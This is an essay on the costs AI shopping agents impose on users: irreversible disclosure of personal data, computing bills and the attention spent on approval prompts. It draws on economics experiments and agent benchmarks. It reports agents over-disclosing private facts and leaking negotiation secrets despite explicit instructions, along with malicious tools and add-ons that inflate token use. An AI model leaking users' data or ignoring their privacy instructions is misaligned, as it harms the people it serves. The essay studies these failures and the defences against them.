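Once an agent has given a shop the user's phone number, nobody can take it back, whereas the user can return a chair the agent bought by mistake. The shop can delete its copy of the number, but it may already have sold others, since copying is free. Cofone's *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), a law review article on why people disclose so much, points out that each transfer or hack adds to the risk of harm. The companies trading the data don't bear all of that risk, so they have a reason to trade too much data.

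People seem to dislike the resale of their personal data in itself. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* finds that people are reluctant to share data when they think about its resale, and that worries about more companies seeing the data don't explain this reluctance.

The harm also depends on who receives the data. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a disclosure is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting, which depend on who is involved, what kind of information is shared and on what terms. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to shopping agents. A user who asks an agent for cheap glucose test strips expects the shop to learn about diabetes, but not about a divorce. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) adds that information can also do harm when it is used later in another setting, as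 when an assistant learns something in a private conversation and uses it in an email to a colleague.

A disclosure does less harm when the recipient already knows the fact, and people seem to take this into account. In *Demand for Privacy from Data Brokers*, Collis, Sen and Wu (2022) showed some participants how exposed their data was. About 25% of them revised the value they put on it, compared with 15% to 16% of a control group, and the revisions tended to be downward.

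### One set of data, two prices

In INSEAD Knowledge's *Putting a Price on Private Data*, Geoff Tomaino, Klaus Wertenbroch and Daniel Walters describe 11 experiments they ran on what people charge for their data. In the basic version, they asked participants how much cash they would want for three hours of their location data, how many units of some good, such as Kindle e-books, they would want instead, and how much cash would be worth as much to them as that many e-books.

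The cash people want for their data should equal the value they place on a non-cash payment they would accept instead, but they usually asked for more when the payment was in cash. In an example from Kaye's *How do consumers value their data?*, a participant wants either $57 or 12 e-books for the data, but values the e-books at only $37.

These answers contain a preference cycle. This participant would rather keep the data than take $47, because they want $57 for it. They would rather have $47 than 13 e-books, which they value at about $40. But they would give up the data for 13 e-books, because 12 would have been enough.

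By paying in e-books, the buyer gets the data for something the participant values at $37 instead of $57. The participant loses $20 of value in a single trade, compared with selling for cash. The buyer can't turn this into a money pump, which would have to take the participant all the way around the cycle, because it can't give the data back once it has seen it.

Tomaino and his coauthors found the same gap for ten types of data, including browsing history, a list of phone apps and a sample of saliva. They didn't find it for labor, which has a known wage. The gap also disappeared when they told participants that the market price for the location data was $51.50. Their explanation is that people don't know what their data is worth, and thinking in cash makes them focus more on its value.

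Most companies offer goods in exchange for data, such as free searches or videos, so this bias works in their favor. An agent could avoid it by setting one price for each fact, whatever it was offered in return. The price might still be wrong, but a counterparty couldn't get a better deal just by offering a free trial instead of a discount.

In *Revealed Privacy Preferences*, Lee and Weber (2025) separated choosing which facts to protect from putting a price on them, two skills that an agent's user would need. Each participant had a report on their intelligence and another on their body composition. Participants made 20 decisions about how many people would view each report, knowing that the researchers might carry out any of these decisions.

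When participants traded privacy for one report against privacy for the other, 63% chose consistently under GARP, a test for contradictory choices under a budget. Lee and Weber's *Online Appendix for Revealed Privacy Preferences* (2023) describes a follow-up in which people made similar choices about monetary losses. About 44% of them were perfectly consistent, so privacy doesn't seem harder to think about than money.

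Participants had trouble pricing their personal data. Only a third were consistent both in choosing what to share and in pricing it, and those who had contradicted themselves in choosing, the simpler task, made much costlier mistakes in pricing. Asking users which of two facts they would rather protect may therefore work better than asking how many dollars each is worth.

An agent that assumes every user wants maximum privacy, instead of asking, may also choose badly for some of them. One analysis in the appendix includes 147 people who leaned toward keeping both reports private and 22 who leaned toward having more people see them.

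### Selling privacy and paying for it

The price people put on privacy also depends on whether they already have it. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein's *What is privacy worth?* (2013) reports a field experiment with 349 women at a Pittsburgh shopping mall. Each could get one of two gift cards for filling in a survey. The $10 card was anonymous, while the $12 card linked the shopper's name to her purchases.

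The researchers gave some shoppers the $10 card and offered to swap it for the $12 one. Of these shoppers, 52.1% refused, giving up $2 to stay anonymous. Other shoppers got the $12 card first and could swap it for the $10 one, but only 9.7% did. Because the researchers assigned the starting card at random, the difference implies that at least 42% of shoppers would have kept whichever card they were given.

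Another group chose between the cards without already holding one. In this group, 42.2% took the anonymous card when its description came first and 26.7% when it came second, but the difference was only marginally significant. In a control group, where the anonymous card was also worth more, 95.7% chose it, so the shoppers understood the task.

Cofone reports that in one experiment, people asked on average 5.47 times as much to give up privacy as they would pay to protect it. For other goods, the typical ratio is 2.92. A shop that knew this could get most people's data by default and charge $2 to keep it private. Many shops could do this to the same person.

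Even a single click can change people's privacy choices. Svirsky (2018), in *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?*, recruited online workers for a survey on their health and finances, then offered them a bonus for logging in with Facebook, which would reveal their public profile and email address. In the direct version, 67% chose privacy over 50 cents. When given a list of prices, most refused to share their Facebook information for $2.50.

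In the veiled version, participants saw a 50-cent bonus and a zero-cent bonus, and knew that one of them came with a loss of privacy. They could click a button to find out which, instantly and for free. 56% didn't click, and only 40% kept their profile private. Svirsky's 2019 revision adds a version with two money bonuses and no privacy at stake, in which people didn't avoid the information this way.

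The experiment spanned the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over an outside company's use of Facebook data. At the scandal's height, the share choosing privacy in the direct version hardly changed, at 64%, but the share in the veiled version rose to 58%. Forty days later, it had fallen back to 46%. The scandal seems to have made people more willing to look, without changing how much they valued their privacy.

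An agent can click the button that shows what personal data will be disclosed every time, since it doesn't have to feel bad about the answer. But delegating to an agent also hides its disclosures from the user. A user who sees only "Air purifier, $189" has no button to show what personal data the shop received.

### Uncertainty or irrationality?

Cofone objects to calling any of this behavior irrational. People don't know who will get their data, what the recipients will do with it or how likely harm is. When the possible harm from disclosure is vague and the benefit is immediate, someone who values privacy can still sensibly give it little weight in a particular decision. On this view, people look inconsistent because they lack information.

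To test this, Cofone let 357 people choose between a $5 Starbucks voucher, which kept their details private, and a $7 one, which meant a website would publish their name and favorite drink. They could choose immediately or wait a week for more information about the website. All the vouchers would arrive on the same day, so deciding sooner wouldn't get anyone a coffee sooner.

If people disclose data because they give in to temptation, those who know this about themselves should pay to commit to the private voucher early. If they are unsure about the risk, they should pay to wait for information. Cofone tested this by charging one group $1 to wait and another $1 to decide immediately. In the control group, which faced neither charge, 22% waited. When waiting cost $1, 14% waited. When deciding immediately cost $1, 61% waited and only 10% paid to commit to privacy. Cofone concludes that people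 value flexibility more than commitment, which suggests that they disclose data because they are unsure about the risk.

The experiment supports that conclusion only weakly. The jump to 61% could reflect people taking the extra dollar they got for waiting, whatever they thought about privacy. The more direct comparison is between the 14% who paid to wait (17 people) and the 10% who paid to commit (12 people), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the control group, 78% decided immediately, although waiting was free and would have given them more information.

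The experiment compares uncertainty with temptation. It doesn't test for cycles or conflicting prices, so it doesn't show whether preferences for privacy are consistent. Cofone says the results don't rule out other biases.

Uncertainty explains well why the gap between cash and e-books disappeared once people knew a market price. It could also help explain the gift card results, if shoppers who were unsure what anonymity was worth took the card they were handed as a hint. But shoppers who do this are easy to exploit, because the counterparty chooses the hint. Svirsky's veiled version is harder to explain this way, since participants could have removed the relevant uncertainty with one free click, and their uncertainty about what might happen to their Facebook data was the same in both versions.

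Uncertainty about a privacy risk can make people protect their data, although Cofone expects it to make them disclose. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, offered 610 people an AI shopping assistant that raised their earnings but might leak their data to a pricing algorithm. When participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, about half used the assistant, the same as in a group with an equal financial risk but no leak. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, the threat of a leak made them significantly less likely to use it.

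People who don't know what their data is worth have to work out a price on the spot, and the form of payment or the default option can then change it. This is the most plausible explanation for their inconsistent prices. Cofone is right that these people may not be foolish, but a counterparty can still profit from the inconsistency.

Cofone's argument suggests a good rule for agents, which is to reveal a fact as late as possible, because a disclosure is permanent and waiting may bring more information. An agent comparing ten chairs could give the user's phone number only to the shop it chose, and only if the delivery required it.

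### What agents give away

Most experiments with agents test what the agents disclose without involving prices. They give an agent a task and facts about its user, only some of them relevant, then check which ones it reveals. In *AgentDAM*, Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025) ran 246 such tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a site for software developers. With their standard instructions, agents using versions of GPT, Llama and Claude leaked irrelevant sensitive information in 12% to 46% of tasks, depending on the model.

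In one task, the agent had to approve a colleague's code, using a conversation that also mentioned someone's upcoming absence. It approved the code and mentioned the absence in its public comment. Nobody had asked for the information or offered anything in return, so this was simple over-disclosure and not a case of the agent valuing personal data inconsistently.

Adding privacy instructions and having the agent reason step by step reduced leaks considerably, with little effect on performance. Asking another model to filter the data first didn't work well. The models could often recognize a leak when Zharmagambetov and colleagues asked them whether a disclosure was appropriate, but they did worse when they had to act, and sometimes leaked data anyway.

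Roh and colleagues tested shopping agents on the live Amazon and eBay sites and counted what the agents revealed by clicking and scrolling as well as by typing. An agent looking for test strips might type "for recently divorced women" into the search box, or type only "glucose test strips" and then click on a category of divorce party supplies. Either way, the agent reveals the divorce to the site, but a filter that checks only typed text would miss the click.

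One study ran 180 tasks with three models (GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini) and two agent programs, for a total of 1,080 runs. Every combination of model and program overshared. In the 90 shopping tasks on Amazon, GPT-4o with one of the programs explicitly revealed irrelevant facts 905 times through clicks and other navigation and 182 times through typing, or about 12 times per task. The total overstates the harm because it counts all irrelevant facts equally, whether they concern a preference for Bluetooth or a divorce.

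In a small test with 13 fictional users, a one-sentence warning to avoid irrelevant information increased disclosures from 58.9 to 86.0 per hundred actions. Roh and colleagues suspect that the warning drew the model's attention to the facts it was supposed to ignore. Removing those facts before the agent started worked much better and raised the share of completed tasks by up to 17.9 percentage points.

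In many of these tasks, then, the disclosure was dominated, because the user gave up privacy and the agent could have shopped at least as well without it. The cause is still over-disclosure, because the test never offered the agent the same fact at two prices. The results may also not carry over to other products, since privacy protection varied widely among the three commercial browsing agents that Roh and colleagues tried.

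In a negotiation, one side can benefit from learning the other's secrets. In *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025), groups of three to seven agents negotiated over matters such as funding and admissions for up to ten rounds. Each agent had private facts that affected what it could accept. In one scenario about renewable energy, an agent let slip that a big new project was coming, and so revealed to another party that it needed a deal quickly.

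Juneja and colleagues ran each model with and without instructions that listed the secrets and the penalties for revealing them. They counted a leak if a judge model could infer all or part of a secret from the conversation.

| Model | Secrets leaked without the instructions | Secrets leaked with the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% |
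| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% |

The instructions helped every model, but only by 4 to 10 percentage points. Most leaks were partial. Even with the instructions, GPT-5 fully revealed 5% of its secrets and hinted at another 20%.

The cause is less clear than in the shopping tests. Juneja and colleagues built each scenario so that an agreement would be possible if everyone knew everything, so an agent might trade a secret for progress. But the agents often failed to reach an agreement, and those with explicit instructions disobeyed them by revealing secrets. Most likely, the agents over-disclosed under pressure. The test didn't check for inconsistency, which would mean the same agent guarding a secret in one negotiation and giving it up for little in return in another.

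Agents may value their users' privacy inconsistently. In the battery experiment by Arunasalam and colleagues, all six models paid $2.50 more to avoid a retailer that sold customer data. An agent that did this and also typed details of its user's divorce into a search box would spend money to protect personal data in one task, then disclose it in another. But the two sets of experiments used different tasks, so they can't show that any one agent does both.

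### Agents that remember

An agent that keeps a memory of its user has more facts to leak. *HEAMS* (2026) compared several memory systems on 729 communication tasks, each with some facts the agent was allowed to mention and some it wasn't. Without a memory, the agent leaked 1.2% of the forbidden facts but was helpful in only 34% of tasks. Given all the user's information, it was helpful in 95% of tasks but leaked 51% of the forbidden facts.

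A system that recalled a fact only when the task needed it did better on balance. It leaked 17% of forbidden facts and was helpful in 70% of tasks. It was helpful without leaking anything in 46% of tasks, compared with 29% when the agent had all the information and 33% when it had no memory. So privacy and usefulness conflict much less when the agent gets only what it needs than when the only choice is between all of a user's data and none of it. This fits the shopping experiment by Roh and colleagues, in which removing irrelevant facts improved both privacy and usefulness.

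Reducing leaks of personal data in one place can increase them in another. *PiSAs* (2026) tested agents working for several users at once. Under the strictest privacy instructions, giving the agents a partly shared memory reduced inappropriate disclosures in their messages from 9.9% to 6.4%. But the agents also wrote private facts into the memory, where the wrong people could see them. Across the levels of privacy instruction, the total rate of such violations rose from 15–28% without memory to 36–50% with it.

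Training can also make over-disclosure worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used CIMemories, a test that gives a model a fictional user's life story and a task, such as applying for a bank loan, and labels each fact as appropriate or inappropriate to share. After additional training to be more helpful, a model might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. In these tests too, the model gets nothing in return for the information, so the loss comes from over-disclosure.

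### Harmless alone, harmful together

Each of these tests looks at one task at a time or averages over many, but a user who keeps an agent for a year cares about everything it has disclosed by the end. *It Takes Two* (2026) used CIMemories to measure how leaks accumulate over a series of tasks. The share of facts that Qwen3-4B, a small model, had leaked at least once kept growing and reached about 26% after 48 tasks. The paper's proposed training method kept this share below 5%. These figures may be hard for others to check, because a large part of the public dataset has missing labels, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026).

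The harm from revealing personal facts can grow faster than the number of facts revealed. *Statistical anonymity* (2022) gives an example. Suppose a shop has 101 customers. Fifty own a car but no dog, 50 own a dog but no car, and one owns neither. If an agent reveals only that its user has no car, or only that its user has no dog, the user could be any of 51 people. If it reveals both, the shop can identify the user.

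This can mislead an agent. Suppose a shop offers $3 each for a user's birth date, postal code and employer's name. The harm to the user is $1 if the shop learns any one of these facts and $2 if it learns any two, but $40 if it learns all three, because together they identify the user.

An agent that considers each fact separately compares the $3 discount with $1 of harm and accepts all three offers. It collects $9 and causes $40 of harm, so the user is $31 worse off. An agent that remembers its earlier disclosures instead calculates the additional harm from the next fact *x*, which is *H*(*A* ∪ {*x*}) − *H*(*A*). For the third fact this is $40 − $2 = $38, so the agent refuses. It keeps the first two discounts and leaves the user $4 better off.

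The agent that lost $31 had no preference cycle and valued each fact correctly on its own, but it made a mistake in adding the values up. A rule forbidding any single disclosure worth more than $2 wouldn't have prevented the loss, because none of the three facts was worth that much by itself.

Statisticians face the same problem when they publish tables based on confidential records. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) describes two releases that look low-risk separately but together cause a catastrophic violation of privacy. A method composes well if analyzing each release separately is enough to put an upper bound on the joint risk. Privacy budgets, which limit the total risk across releases, rely on this property.

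An agency can keep a list of its own releases, but the user's data may be spread across many shops, none of which knows what the others have. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) examines organizations that independently publish anonymized data about some of the same people, and warns that keeping track of them all is increasingly difficult. If the birth date, postal code and employer's name had each gone to a different shop, and all three shops had sold them to the same data broker, the broker could have identified the user just as easily.

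Even an agent's own record of what it told each shop would leave out what the shops learned elsewhere. The evidence on memory also counts against keeping a record, because an agent that remembers past tasks has more to leak. But an agent that forgets them can't notice when it is about to disclose the third fact. Ordinary code could instead keep a list of which kinds of fact went to which shop, without the facts themselves. The model could then check the list without seeing the user's birth date.

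### Data in place of a price

A service that charges no money does not count against a spending mandate, even if the user provides personal data in exchange. By contrast, European Union Directive 2019/770, whose rules have applied since January 2022, gives consumers rights over digital content and digital services, such as apps, whether they pay money or provide personal data instead. The main exception is when a company uses the data only to supply the service or comply with the law.

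Suppose an agent signs its user up for a free price-tracking app, which keeps the user's purchase history for advertising. If the app doesn't work as promised, the directive lets the user require the company to fix it and, if that fails, end the contract. The user can't ask for a price reduction, because the app was free. To make up for this, the user can end the contract even over a minor fault, which a paying customer can't do.

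The directive doesn't put a value on the data. Its preamble says that personal data isn't a commodity, because protecting it is a fundamental right. The directive doesn't cover sales of ordinary physical goods, so it wouldn't help with the phone numbers that shops collect in exchange for discounts on chairs and air purifiers. It also generally doesn't apply when a company collects only metadata, such as browsing history, unless national law treats that as a contract. Many of the clicks that Roh and colleagues counted would therefore probably fall outside it.

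Ending the contract doesn't bring the data back. EU data protection law gives users the right to have a company erase their data in many circumstances, and Cofone supports this right because it lets people change their minds as new risks appear. The price-tracking company might have to delete the purchase history. But if an advertiser had already used that history to work out how much the user would pay for a chair, it would still know the amount.

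## Time, computing power and attention

An agent uses up time, computing power and attention as soon as it starts choosing what to order, and canceling the order doesn't recover them. A user's phone number, by contrast, stays private until the agent shares it.

Elapsed time runs from the user's instruction to the result. The user's own time is the part of it that the user can't spend on anything else, plus the time taken by any chores the agent causes later. If an agent compares air purifiers for an hour while its user is at the movies, the user loses no time, but a user who stands outside a station for an hour while the agent looks for a hotel room loses the whole hour. A quick agent can also waste its user's time, for instance by taking two minutes to order a purifier that is too big for the bedroom and takes an afternoon to send back.

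Attention overlaps with the user's time, since answering a prompt takes a few seconds. But someone who has already answered fifty prompts today may have plenty of time for another and still not read it.

Computing power has a bill of its own, which the spending cap doesn't count.

### A token bill

Peeters, Steiner and colleagues (2025) measured how much computing a shopping agent uses in *WebMall*. They built four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 offers and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest offer for a particular component and buying it. An agent that used GPT-5.4 and read each page as structured text took an average of 128 seconds and 25 steps per task, where a step is a single action such as a click. It read an average of 148,250 tokens per task and wrote 2,178, or about 5,900 read and 87 written per step.

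At GPT-5.4's prices, a task cost 40 cents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a newer model's price as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. If that model took the same steps and split the pages into the same tokens, each task would cost $1.27 ($1.186 for reading and $0.087 for writing), or about 5 cents per step. Anthropic recommends starting with a different model for most everyday work, so many shopping agents would probably cost less.

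The $1.27 is 0.7% of the price of a $189 air purifier and 8.5% of the price of a $15 pack of batteries, but comparing it with what the search saves makes more sense. The agent that bought the purifier spent an hour comparing models and got $15 off in exchange for the user's phone number. At 128 seconds per task, an hour is long enough for 28 tasks. These would cost about $11 with GPT-5.4, which is most of the discount, and $36 with Fable 5.2, which is more than twice the discount.

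Failed attempts raise the average cost of a completed purchase. The GPT-5.4 agent completed 62.5% of the tasks that ran from search to payment. At that rate and Fable 5.2's prices, each completed purchase would cost about $2 if a failure costs as much as a success.

Caching can lower the cost of processing text. When a model rereads text it has recently processed, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal price. This helps most when an agent works through one long conversation. It helps less when a shopping agent keeps loading new pages, because Anthropic charges the full price for each one.

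### How an agent wastes steps

Suppose the better of two air purifiers is worth only $1 more to the user. An agent that picked one at random would lose the user 50 cents on average, which is about the price of ten steps. An agent that takes twenty steps to find the better one makes the right choice, but spends about $1 to avoid an average loss of 50 cents. Computing can also be the smaller part of the waste. In the case of the hotel agent's swaps, the 120,000 tokens would cost about a dollar, but the user also lost an hour.

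Reopening a decision incurs the full computing cost again. An agent that ran a full search every day for a month, in case the price had dropped, would use $38 of computing, about as much as a 20% discount on the purifier would save.

Long negotiations use more computing power than their length suggests, because an agent usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn. If the first call contains *p* tokens and each later call adds *d*, then *N* calls process *Np* + *dN*(*N* − 1)/2 tokens. With 2,000 tokens at the start and 300 more per round, ten rounds of haggling take 33,500 tokens and thirty rounds take 190,500, almost six times as many. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, some of the weaker models haggled for the full thirty rounds.

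The best measurements of agents repeating themselves come from programming. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 software problems four times each. For a given model and problem, the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and some runs used 30 times as many as others on the same task. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then leveled off. In the expensive runs, agents kept viewing and editing the same files, and for the less efficient models about half of all file actions were repeats.

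Agents also used more tokens on problems they couldn't solve. Bai and colleagues compared 230 problems that every model solved with 100 that every model failed. GPT-5 used less than half a million extra tokens on the failures, and Kimi-K2 used about two million. Bai and colleagues think the models probably have no reliable way to recognize a hopeless task and stop. At Fable 5.2's prices, two million extra tokens would cost $16 if the model read them all as new text and 40 cents if it read them all from the cache. Under most pricing plans, users pay for failed tasks too.

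Viewing a file again is closer to an ordinary error than to a preference cycle, since nothing suggests that the agent preferred each file to the last. Bai and colleagues tested models as recent as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but newer models have since come out and may waste less.

### When the counterparty sets the bill

A shop can unintentionally make an agent's search expensive. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, gave agents the same shopping tasks through different connections to the same four shops. Agents that clicked through ordinary web pages used 241,000 tokens, took 291 seconds and cost 52 cents per task. When the shops answered questions through NLWeb, an interface built for agents, the same tasks took 71,000 tokens, 53 seconds and 10 cents, and the agents found the right products more often. The shop decides whether to build such an interface, but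 whoever pays for the agent bears the extra 42 cents per task if it doesn't.

A counterparty can also inflate the bill on purpose. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested malicious versions of the outside tools that agents call on, across six models. The tools still did their job, but the cost of a query rose by as much as 658 times. The multiple is so large partly because the original queries cost so little. The attacked runs went past 60,000 tokens, and 60,000 tokens would cost $2.40 at Fable 5.2's prices even if the model had written all of them.

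*SkillBloat* (2026) examined third-party add-ons for coding agents. The most effective malicious add-ons multiplied token use by 5.4 to 10.2 on average, depending on the agent and model, and by 76 in the worst case. They raised the cost of one very simple task from $0.21 to $5.41. If an add-on made the $1.27 shopping task ten times as expensive, the computing would cost nearly as much as the $15 discount on the purifier.

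When an attacker makes an agent use extra computing power, whoever pays for the model pays for it. The attacker receives none of that money, so a shop has little reason to do this unless it sells the computing or wants to keep agents away. But the user may not notice the attack, because the right product arrives at the right price and the extra computing is charged to a different account.

*Persistent Billable State* (2026) measures such inflation over a whole session by dividing the number of tokens the model reads across all calls by the number it reads in the first call. For the negotiations above, this ratio is about 17 after ten rounds and 95 after thirty, with no attacker. A high ratio is evidence of an attack only if ordinary sessions of the same kind have much lower ratios.

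### Thinking in money or in time

An agent meant to save its user's time has to learn what that time is worth, but people's preferences about time might be too unstable to learn. Most people seem to think that prices make their choices more consistent. In *Money, Time, and the Stability of Consumer Preferences* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2015), 21 of the 33 people asked thought so, and three thought the opposite.

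Experiments by Lee and colleagues supported all three claims. In one, 166 students chose between every pair of nine flights. All the students saw ratings for each flight's service and entertainment. One group also saw the fare, another saw the flight's duration, and a control group saw neither. The researchers counted the preference cycles in each person's choices. Nine options contain 84 sets of three, so choosing at random would produce 21 cycles on average.

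They repeated this with software, where the time was for setup, and twice with vacation resorts, where it was the length of the stay.

| Average cycles per person | Neither varied | Time varied | Price varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 2.18 | 2.85 | 4.33 |
| Software | 2.92 | 3.59 | 5.96 |
| Resorts | 2.57 | 2.07 | 4.32 |
| Resorts, repeated | 1.86 | 1.43 | 3.29 |

People who saw prices took about as long to choose as people who saw durations, and rated the task about as difficult, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap. Lee and colleagues think that prices make people weigh costs and benefits piece by piece, while durations make them imagine the experience as a whole. A high price can also seem like a reason to avoid a camera at one moment and a sign that the camera is good at another, and someone who switches between these readings will contradict themselves.

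Another experiment tested this explanation with ten cameras. People who saw prices averaged 9.80 cycles, compared with 3.52 for those who didn't. The average for people who saw prices fell to 4.15 when the instructions presented a higher price as a sign of quality, and to 5.97 when they presented it as money that couldn't be spent on other things. When the instructions presented both meanings, the average was 9.67.

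Some of these results are fragile. In an experiment that prompted people to think about money or time before choosing flights, the difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included three people who had rushed. But the direction was the same every time, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole set.

The larger problem for a shopping agent is that time was only a feature of the product in these experiments, and nobody had to give up an hour to get a lower fare. Lee and colleagues expect that people would be less consistent if they had to give up their own time. An agent faces that trade-off when it decides whether to search for another hour to save $5. The experiments therefore don't show that users can value an hour consistently in dollars, but they do suggest that a user should tell the agent what a price means, for example that a cheaper purifier is better as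 long as it fits the room.

### The price of asking

An approval rule protects the user's money but takes up their attention. If an agent sends *n* requests a day and the user needs *s* seconds to answer each one, answering them takes *ns* seconds a day. Recent experiments give some idea of *s*.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Those who had to approve all 18 of its actions spent 142 seconds doing so, or about 8 seconds per action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about requests involving email, documents and procurement. The median decision took 16 seconds with a conventional prompt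 that described only the next action, and 33 seconds with one that also restated the user's original instructions and linked the earlier steps to their combined result.

| Requests per day | At 8 seconds | At 16 seconds | At 33 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| 20 | 2.7 minutes | 5.3 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 100 | 13 minutes | 27 minutes | 55 minutes |

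Twenty careful decisions a day take 67 hours a year. If an hour of the user's time is worth $20, each of those decisions costs 18 cents and an 8-second glance costs 4 cents. These figures leave out the time the user needs to get back to the task the prompt interrupted.

Standing rules may save users little time. Yan let another group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. The number of prompts fell from 18 to 11, but the total time, including setting the rules, fell only from 142 to 129 seconds, and that difference could be due to chance. The setup time would matter less over a month than over the one day simulated. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the rules left the decision for later.

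### Whether people read what they approve

The slower decisions in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were also better. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, and people approved 55% of these with the conventional prompt and 24% with the most informative one. Approvals of harmless requests also fell, from 92% to 86%. With a plain list of everything the agent had done, people approved 33% of the unsafe requests, but the list took 39 seconds to read. It is uncertain whether the linked version works better than the plain list, but both work much better than the conventional prompt.

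These volunteers were probably more alert than most users, because every other request they saw was bad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which bad requests were rare. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

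Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose than real users, because they weren't working on their own projects. But they caught 13.6% of the commands, so even a much more careful group would miss most of them.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users approve them without reading. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting. People seem to consider questions about what they want done and click through questions about how to do it. This suggests that a shopping agent should ask one question about the whole purchase, including what the shop will learn about the user, rather than ten questions along the way.

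Some users turn off an agent's permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt had shown a command without making its effects clear.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that how closely people check a request depends on trust, the importance of the task and how rushed they are. They warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, since these may come from fatigue. If a developer built an agent to learn preferences from approvals, it could wrongly conclude from a tired user's clicks that the user likes automatic renewals.

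Approval rules can fail to protect even money. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day went beyond what the user had asked for. Among people asked to approve each action individually, 35% agreed to $12 of travel insurance they hadn't requested, and 32% agreed to a $25 airport lounge pass.

By a rough calculation, a prompt is worth answering only if the user catches enough bad requests. Suppose one request in a hundred would cost the user $40, so that approving everything loses 40 cents per request on average. A conventional prompt that catches 45% of the bad requests saves 18 cents and takes attention worth 9 cents. The more informative prompt catches 76%, saves 30 cents and takes attention worth 18. If we ignore the good requests that users refuse by mistake, both prompts are worth answering, and the slower, more informative one is slightly better. But a user who catches only 5% of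 the bad requests saves 2 cents, less than the 4 cents' worth of attention that an 8-second glance takes.

### Timeouts, step limits and prepaid computing

The limits that agents already run under largely do for computing power what a spending cap does for money. Peeters and colleagues stopped every agent after 50 steps. One set of agents, which used the model Qwen 3.6 Plus and saw only screenshots, kept clicking on the same thing and completed almost none of the tasks. They averaged 49 steps, and the limit held the loss to about 7 cents and six minutes per task.

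A step limit usually applies to one task and resets for the next. An agent that searches every day for a month can take 1,500 steps without exceeding a limit of 50 per task. Preventing this would require a limit on the total number of steps across tasks.

Choosing the limit is also hard because an agent can't reliably predict how much computing it will need. When Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their own token use, every model's estimate was too low, and the correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39. Two of the models spent more than twice as much on the prediction as on the task. Past runs are a better guide. The 50-step limit in *WebMall* was twice what the GPT-5.4 agent normally needed.

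A limit on the wrong quantity can do little or backfire. *SkillBloat* found that capping how much an agent writes reduced the inflation but could also disrupt the task. Writing accounts for less than a tenth of the bill in a shopping trip like those in *WebMall*, so capping it can save only a little. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describes an experiment that removed 38% of the text that tools returned to an agent. The bill rose by 7% because the agent took extra turns to look for the missing text.

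Prepaid computing caps the bill, but wasted work still uses up the allowance. If an agent uses all of a subscriber's monthly tokens shopping for an air purifier, the subscriber pays nothing extra but can't use the agent for a tax return that month. A timeout limits how long the agent runs, but not how much of the user's time the task takes. If the agent gives up after ten minutes, the user may have to do the shopping, and if it buys the wrong purifier, the user may spend an afternoon returning it.

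Attention is the hardest of the three to protect with a limit, because reaching one of the other limits often means asking the user what to do. Claude Code, for example, goes back to asking for manual approval if its automatic check blocks the agent three times in a row or twenty times in a session. A limit on the number of prompts would need a rule for what happens when they run out. Refusing everything after that would make the purchase fail, while approving everything would leave the user with no protection.

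Automatic checks use computing power instead of human attention, which is usually worthwhile. A check that read 2,000 tokens would cost 1.6 cents at Fable 5.2's prices, compared with 4 cents for a person's 8-second glance. Hossain and colleagues found that one agent's unsafe effects fell from 43% to 5% when a program tracked where its files came from and blocked actions that broke the user's instructions.

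The saving depends on letting the check block actions as well as approve them. Yan gave a third group an automatic reviewer that could approve an action or pass it to the user, but couldn't block one. It recognized all seven actions that nobody had asked for and passed them to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

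## Contracts and reputation

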